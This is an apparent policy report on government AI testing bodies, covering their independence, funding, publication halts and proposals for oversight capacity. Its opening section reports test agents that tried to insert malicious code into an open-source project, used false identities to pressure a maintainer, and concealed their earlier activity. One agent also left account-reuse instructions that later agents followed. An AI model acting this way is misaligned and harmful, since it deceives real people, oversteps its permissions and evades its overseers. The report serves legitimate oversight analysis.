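The test compared seven models over 122 runs. In ten runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

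| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five and GPT-5.6 Sol in one in 35. The runs were not independent, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly strong evidence of a difference between the models. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

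AISI called the behaviour new because it had never before seen an agent send harmful files and manipulative messages to real people. The companies had already seen unsanctioned hacking, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. AISI's report gave the public a detailed account from a body with no product to protect.

AISI had its own reputation to protect, but the report is fairly frank about its mistakes. Some instructions misled the agents into treating the task as unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough. It had no system for monitoring this test live. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

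So public testers can be as careless as companies, even with a large budget. AISI said it would ask METR to review the incident, and it has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate it. AISI could observe what Mythos 5 did without help, but knowing how Anthropic trained the model would help explain why it did it. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive such information.

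### What AISI can do with a warning

AISI can warn a company, ministers or the public, but it has no power to act on a warning itself. In late November 2026, for example, AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham the letter about AI companies' use of AI to build its successors. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained highly uncertain. Burnham quoted this to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

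A few pages from a public team had therefore reached the top of government within days. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Burnham then asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The announcement included new legal duties to report cyber attacks on essential services, but no duty for frontier companies to open their models to AISI. Burnham instead wants other countries to agree on common safeguards in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. AISI will publish proposed standards for those talks.

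### The threatened cuts of 2025

The American body nearly lost most of its staff before it had built much of a record. In November and December 2024, then called the US AI Safety Institute, it published joint tests with AISI of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, news organisations reported that his administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

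The administration was targeting employees on probation, which typically lasts for their first year. The institute was new, and Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explains that most of its staff were still on probation, so cuts of about 15% across NIST could have been fatal to it. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

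Supporters of the institute argued that the savings would be trivial. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted the world to follow American standards.

The institute survived and became CAISI, a change that The Next Web describes as a shift in emphasis away from safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all agreed to work with the institute, while the reported plan came from the government, so the more immediate threat to American testing in 2025 came from the White House than from the companies.

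### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the instruction as a pause while the government implemented Trump's executive order of 2 June. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

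The halt had a plausible security reason. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report might show an attacker which model to use. The executive order was also about to make the government's tests of hacking ability secret. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the halt may have been due as much to a dispute over who controlled testing.

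AISI's practice suggests that a complete halt was unnecessary, because a government can publish results and describe its tests while still withholding the methods an attacker would want. That spring, AISI published evaluations of both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with success rates and a description of the tests, so the American public could learn more about American models from a British agency than from an American one.

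At least one joint result appeared after the order. In July 2026 AISI published an assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. This may have been an exception for joint work, or the halt may not have applied to Chinese models. Either way, the administration had little reason to hide the finding. If an agency can publish only when its results suit the government, the published results will be accurate but give a misleading picture.

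OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened only a week before news of the halt. This does not fit well with a simple theory of capture, in which a company wants its tester to be weak. OpenAI may have thought that a respected federal tester would make its models easier to sell or head off stricter state laws, or it may have found the tests useful. Whatever its purpose, the order protected companies from unwelcome publicity. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

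### Who runs CAISSI

The centre lost its leader again in July, while the halt was in force, when Chris Fall resigned. Fall had taken over in April after officials removed Collin Burns. He had come from the Commerce Department, where he advised the deputy secretary, and had earlier spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that the acting director, Arvind Raman, had by then spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job. Commerce officials expected to name someone within weeks, but Raman was still acting director in November.

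The White House had meanwhile been gaining control of the centre. Around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, to manage it jointly with him, according to a report by The Information relayed by Reuters. A White House official said the October plan to make three of the centre's senior officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. One of the two men was among those who had ordered the centre to stop publishing.

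The informal reporting line to the White House that ABC News described in November is harder to scrutinise than a formal transfer would be. The commerce secretary is still officially responsible for the centre, so members of Congress who want to know who ordered a change to a report may question the wrong person.

No evidence has emerged that officials have altered or softened the centre's findings to suit the White House or the technology industry, as critics fear. But such changes would be hard to detect while publication is halted, because outsiders have no report to compare with the company's claims or AISI's tests.

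On the other hand, a body with so small a budget and no permanent head can reasonably hope that closeness to the president will bring it prominence and money. A finding is useless if nobody with power reads it, and the White House can act on a warning much faster than NIST can. Britain's experience somewhat supports this view. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 and received its extra £120 million in October, and the prime minister quoted its letter in November. But Burnham was already worried about AI and might have done the same if AISI had stayed in its old department.

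### Independence from companies and from ministers

Public funding protects CAISI's staff from pressure by AI companies, which don't pay their salaries and can't dismiss them, but the president's officials can still dismiss them. A testing team can therefore be independent of companies and still depend on the government of the day, which may want good news about AI for its own reasons. It may have promised economic growth, be competing with China or be in a dispute with one developer.

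A company that cannot influence a testing team directly can lobby the team's political superiors, who need no technical knowledge to cut its budget or delay a report. More engineers would make CAISI's results more accurate, but those engineers would not decide whether anyone outside government saw the results.

AISI has the same weakness, although the British government has mostly used its control in helpful ways. Meyer notes that when ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they also said it would no longer work on issues such as bias and disinformation. This showed that ministers could decide which risks it studied. AISI still did some work related to politics, publishing studies later that year on how well chatbots inform voters and how models persuade people. The persuasion study had more than 76,000 participants.

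The letter to Burnham is a more recent example. AISI published it at the prime minister's request on the afternoon he spoke to the parliamentary committee, and its warning supported his plans for the G20. A prime minister who had just promised voters an AI boom might have kept the same letter private. The test results AISI regularly publishes are better evidence of its independence, since they include embarrassing findings about companies that ministers want to invest in Britain and about AISI's own mistakes.

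While the American halt lasts, AISI's reports are also a partial check on CAISSI. If American officials played down a danger that AISI had measured in the same model, outsiders could compare the officials' statements with AISI's public result. This works only for models that AISI can test. That is one reason the White House's short-lived request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI mattered to Americans as well as to the British.

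## Proposals for reducing dependence, and the dispute over whether they suffice

AISI and its American counterpart need a company's consent to examine an unreleased model, and the American centre is also short of money and staff. Researchers, think tanks and campaigners have proposed ways to make governments less dependent on AI companies, from regular public measurements to inspectors inside company offices. Each proposal would remove only some of the dependence.

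### Regular measurement from outside

Two years before Britain set up its taskforce, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. The proposal drew on tests of facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that several companies' systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than 100 systems and also found large disparities. Because developers keep changing their products, Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing instead of occasional audits like these. They also wanted governments to track research progress, the computing power behind new models and cases of harm.

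Governments would use only what an ordinary customer can get, so they would not need the companies' consent. They could start cheaply with pilot projects, each tied to a decision that officials have to make. Outsiders could do some of the work, but governments would keep the datasets and search tools so that they could repeat a measurement without relying on a particular contractor.

The proposal explicitly excludes privileged access to companies' internal information. It therefore does not cover training or internal use, and a government would discover a dangerous ability only after customers had it. This limit suited AI companies, including Anthropic, where Clark already worked, but it also meant that governments could have started at once without new laws.

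### Examiners inside the companies

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal law that goes much further. It would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Government staff would test these companies' models, and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors would inspect their safety practices. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has not responded, and inspections can reveal that the company never ran a test it had promised.

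Companies would also report on how far they have automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. The reports would rely mainly on figures that examiners can audit, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI output that a human checks. The government would then receive regular information about the internal use of AI that most worries AISI's directors.

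ARI does not give a budget for its plan, which lists five kinds of risk. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers. If each developer needed four examiners for each kind of risk, the government would need about 100 examiners.

ARI thinks the government can maintain enough expertise but probably could not keep up with examinations as the number of models grows. Accredited private firms could eventually take over much of the work of checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. Officials would always judge for themselves whether the framework is good enough.

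This proposal would do the most to reduce information asymmetry. But Congress would have to pass it, and the examiners could become as deferential as the bank supervisors in New York did. To prevent this, ARI would rotate the examiners and restrict them from taking jobs at the companies they examine.

### Research centres and experts on call

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for the classified tests that the June 2026 executive order created. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. They also have secure facilities, technical staff and existing Pentagon contracts, so they could start sooner than a new agency.

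Adding an assessor takes time, and the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The research centres would also need the company to hand over the model. The federation wants the centres to catch the National Security Agency's mistakes, but that agency belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the assessors.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps of experts for emergencies. The corps would recruit members from companies, universities and nonprofits, obtain their security clearances in advance, train them together perhaps twice a year and call them up for as many as 130 days a year. A Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000 and often takes about a year, so clearing people beforehand could save months in a crisis.

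A reserve would be cheap. Security clearances for 200 reservists would cost about $1 million, and their pay would total about $3 million a year if each served 20 days at the top normal federal salary. But the cost is low partly because their employers would keep paying them. The Institute for Law & AI urges companies to top up reservists' government pay as far as the law allows and to let them keep earning shares.

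The corps would therefore help the government respond faster but would not make it much less dependent on AI companies. If an OpenAI model caused the emergency, the reservists who knew the model best would have the clearest conflict of interest, and OpenAI would want them at the company, fixing the problem.

### Sharing work between countries

Countries could also pool their testers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to work together on the science of AI safety. Japan also has an AI safety institute. Sharing specialists and methods would save money, and separate tests of the same model would help governments spot mistakes. On the 0-to-1 risk scale used earlier, a test with a typical error of 0.2 leaves an expected loss of 0.04. Averaging two independent tests of that quality halves the loss to 0.02.

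But if both countries use the same flawed benchmark, averaging their results gains nothing. Khan adds that common standards spare companies duplicate work but also make it easier for industry to shape the rules, because there is only one set to influence. Governments may therefore do better to share their methods and results while designing some of their tests separately.

Pooling also makes the smaller partner depend on the larger partner's government. In September 2026, for example, the White House briefly held up access to new models for Britain's AISI.

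### Fees on developers

New York will fund its new AI office through pro rata charges on large frontier developers, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The charges are required by law, so a company cannot withhold funding from a regulator that displeases it, and the office has less need to compete for money in each year's budget.

Dividing the bill equally would burden small developers most. If five developers shared a $100 million budget, each would pay $20 million, which is a fifth of what the smallest developer under ARI's plan spends on training but very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer to small developers but would leave the regulator relying on one or two large payers.

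Fees could also make private evaluators more independent. ARI proposes that developers pay evaluators through a fund run by the regulator, with a limit on how much of an evaluator's income could come from any one developer. But funding does not guarantee access to a model, and companies that pay fees may expect something in return, as drug companies did when they negotiated review deadlines.

### Taking advice in public

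Some reliance on companies' advice is unavoidable, and von Knebel recommends making it public. Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish the comments they receive on a proposed rule and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. If the White House had done this for its testing framework in August 2026, outsiders would know what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for and what they got. Canada's energy regulator pays nonprofits and individuals to take part in hearings, which helps them compete with well-funded companies.

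These measures cost little, but officials cannot use them to find out what a company left out of its comments. They must also choose their advisers carefully. Von Knebel reports that the EU's expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, which led to accusations of "ethics washing".

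### AI tools for regulators

A testing body could use AI to get more done with the same staff. The three investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days to review more than 70,000 messages. If each message were 1,000 tokens long, a model could read them all for about $700 at June 2026 prices. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) suggests that NIST could use AI to test new systems quickly and that other agencies could use it to monitor compliance automatically.

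Vaintrob also warns that companies could use their position as suppliers of these tools to evade oversight. Suppose the American testing centre used an OpenAI model to search OpenAI's records for signs of danger. OpenAI could raise the price or withdraw the model, and might be able to see what officials were looking for. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, the model might miss the same problems as the company's internal monitors, because OpenAI had trained both in similar ways.

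Regulators can reduce this new dependence by planting known faults in the records to see which a tool finds, and by using models from several companies. Two models that each overlook 20% of faults would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but the second model adds nothing if similar training makes both overlook the same faults. An open model run on publicly owned computers would keep the work private, though it would be a few months behind the best closed models.

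Someone still has to judge whether the tools work. Von Knebel argues that a regulator that borrows expertise without building its own may become more dependent over time. The same is probably true of a regulator that borrows software.

### A budget for 200 technical staff

A permanent public team of 200 technical staff would be roughly twice the size of AISI's. Half of company pay is a reasonable starting point for its salaries, since AISI already recruits good people for less. Anthropic's advertised range for safety researchers in London has a midpoint of £315,000, half of which is £157,500, or about $210,000.

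Company pay is much more expensive to match when shares are included. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. A government has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay half of their value, $750,000, in cash. The average covers about 4,000 staff of all kinds, and a few very large awards may raise it, so the second row of the table is probably too high for a typical tester. The last column assumes that pensions and payroll taxes add 30%.

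| Basis | Pay per person | Pay for 200 people | Total staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of salary | $210,000 | $42 million | $55 million |
| Half of salary and shares | $960,000 | $192 million | $250 million |

The next table shows how many people current and proposed budgets could employ at these rates if they paid for nothing else. According to NIST (2026), the administration asked Congress to raise the budget of CAISI, as the American centre was then called, from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 financial year. Khan estimates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year.

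| Annual budget | Staff at half of salary | Staff at half of salary and shares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $10 million | 36 | 8 |
| CAISI under the 2027 request, $28 million | 102 | 22 |
| AISI, about $88 million | 322 | 70 |
| CAISI under the draft House bill, about $100 million | 366 | 80 |

Britain could therefore already afford 200 people at half of company salaries, though it would have to cut other work. The United States could not, even if Congress approved the whole 2027 request. Pay rules are an obstacle in both countries, because a salary of $210,000 is above the normal federal limit of about $197,000, and £157,500 is above AISI's top rate of £145,000.

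Khan argues that a testing body's main costs are scarce experts and secure computers, because running a model is cheap compared with training one. But 20 large tests at $2.8 million each would cost $56 million, about as much as the whole team at half of salary. Tests would be a minor expense only if companies supplied the queries free or at a steep discount, and the government would then still depend on their generosity. Together, the team and the 20 tests would cost an estimated $111 million to $306 million a year, excluding secure facilities and support staff.

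The Institute for Law & AI says that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive". Matching AI companies' full pay, including shares, for 200 people would cost about $500 million a year. That is 18 times CAISI's requested budget but less than 0.01% of federal spending. The government could afford it, but Congress might not want to pay testers several times the president's salary.

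### The charge that regulation becomes an industry project

Some critics worry that even a well-funded team would give official approval to standards that companies had written. Khan makes this argument about a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop important test methods together with the companies it tests. It would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

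The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the centre's capacity. If each evaluation needed ten people for the whole period the law allows, the 36 people the centre could now employ at half of company salaries could run three evaluations at once. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month, two models would go on sale untested, whereas a team of 200 could test all five. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission.

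Greater government capacity would not settle who decides what counts as dangerous. Khan writes that a "neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". A respected public body could make the problem worse by lending its authority to the companies' preferences. But Khan accepts that officials need industry's technical knowledge. The proposed remedy is for the public body to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say itself. Khan also thinks government staff could assess about five developers directly, without waiting for a market of private assessors to form.

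Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes a similar complaint about the White House accord of September 2026, objecting that it leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord gives the companies the president's endorsement but adds little to the government's power over them.

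Critics also fear that regulation will protect established companies. Khan calls audits and tests a possible "tollbooth" for start-ups that reach the frontier. Von Knebel cites the large credit rating agencies, which lobbied for an official designation that kept competitors out. For AI, the burden depends on how many tests are required and how long they take. One $2.8 million test is about 3% of the $100 million a year that brings a developer under ARI's plan, but a test for each of the five risks in the plan would take 14%. Training costs are a much higher barrier than either, though a long delay could hurt a company with only one product.

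### The case for building capacity anyway

Like the critics, Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have little expertise or information. They also assume that companies are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They conclude that governments should begin with broad principles, supervise companies closely and "urgently build up regulatory capacity". Rules could become more specific as regulators learn.

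The first stage is the weak point. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles are harder to enforce than specific rules, so this approach requires the most judgment from regulators when they have the least experience. They argue that a regulator can judge whether a company's practice is adequate before it can write a good rule. This is plausible for ordinary security measures, but the FAA could not judge MCAS without understanding it. If regulators never gain the promised capacity, companies will keep deciding what the principles mean.

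A regulator can still restrain a company while checking only part of what it reports. Suppose a company makes five false statements and officials can check a quarter of all its statements. If the company cannot predict which ones they will choose, they have a 76% chance of catching at least one false statement. This works only if the regulator has access to the underlying records and enough skill to recognise a false statement. Random checks also do not reveal a danger the company never investigated.

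Khan thinks a check without a veto could be enough for most risks, if companies had to publish the government's findings before releasing a model and were liable for severe harm afterwards. This combination is weakest for catastrophes, because a court judgment cannot undo them.

Advocates also warn against inaction. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments did nothing, the information gap would widen, surprises would lead to hurried and badly informed laws, and companies would fund measurement bodies to suit themselves. Some later events fit these predictions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, and the White House abruptly imposed export controls on an Anthropic model in June 2026.

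These events support the argument less than they seem to, because they happened after Britain and the United States had set up public testing bodies, so having some public capacity was not enough to prevent them. But without those bodies, the public would know less about the models, since AISI published results that no company had. Leaving companies alone would keep such knowledge with them and do nothing to remove their influence over politicians.

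### Whether public teams can keep up

Vaintrob expects the gap between government and the private sector in the use of AI to widen. Governments have too few technical staff, old computer systems and slow purchasing rules, while AI companies get the newest models first and must use them to compete. Even if a government stays only one year behind, its disadvantage grows when AI improves faster each year.

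This is a reason to expect governments to fall behind in using AI, but a regulator does not need to match a company at everything. AISI found jailbreaks in every system it tested, though it could not have built any of them. The concern about falling behind is stronger for a company's internal research, because reviewing that work may soon require AI almost as capable as the AI that produced it. Vaintrob does not think the gap is inevitable and recommends hiring more technical staff, as well as planning for the possibility that governments fail to keep up.

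Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could concentrate on a few companies because progress came mainly from pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. If that changed, more companies using more varied methods might reach the frontier, and officials would have more to watch. This had not happened by mid-2026, when Khan still counted only about five frontier developers. But a law that identifies dangerous models by their training computation could still miss an efficient one, so ARI proposes that the regulator review its threshold regularly. Caputo also concludes that regulators need more capacity.

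### A strong state team as a concentration of power

The opposite worry is that government testers might become too powerful. OpenAI's proposal calls for several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". The company has an obvious interest in a weak gatekeeper, but others without that interest share part of the concern. The Federation of American Scientists objects to concentrating authority in the National Security Agency, and Vaintrob warns that the first part of government to master AI could gain power at the expense of the others.

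A testing team that cannot block a release has little power of its own, but its findings could still help a president to punish one company or favour another, especially if they are secret. Khan adds that a body free to rewrite its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most, which will often be a company. The usual American safeguard is to make an agency publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. This slows the agency down, which is a drawback when new models appear every few months.

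ARI's plan tries to limit state power while still letting the government act quickly. Named senior officials could immediately halt the development or use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The law itself would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. To extend an order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe and imminent harm, and a judge would have to weigh the government's evidence against the company's within a short time. If the government's experts had relied on the company for their facts, the judge would have little independent evidence on which to uphold the order.
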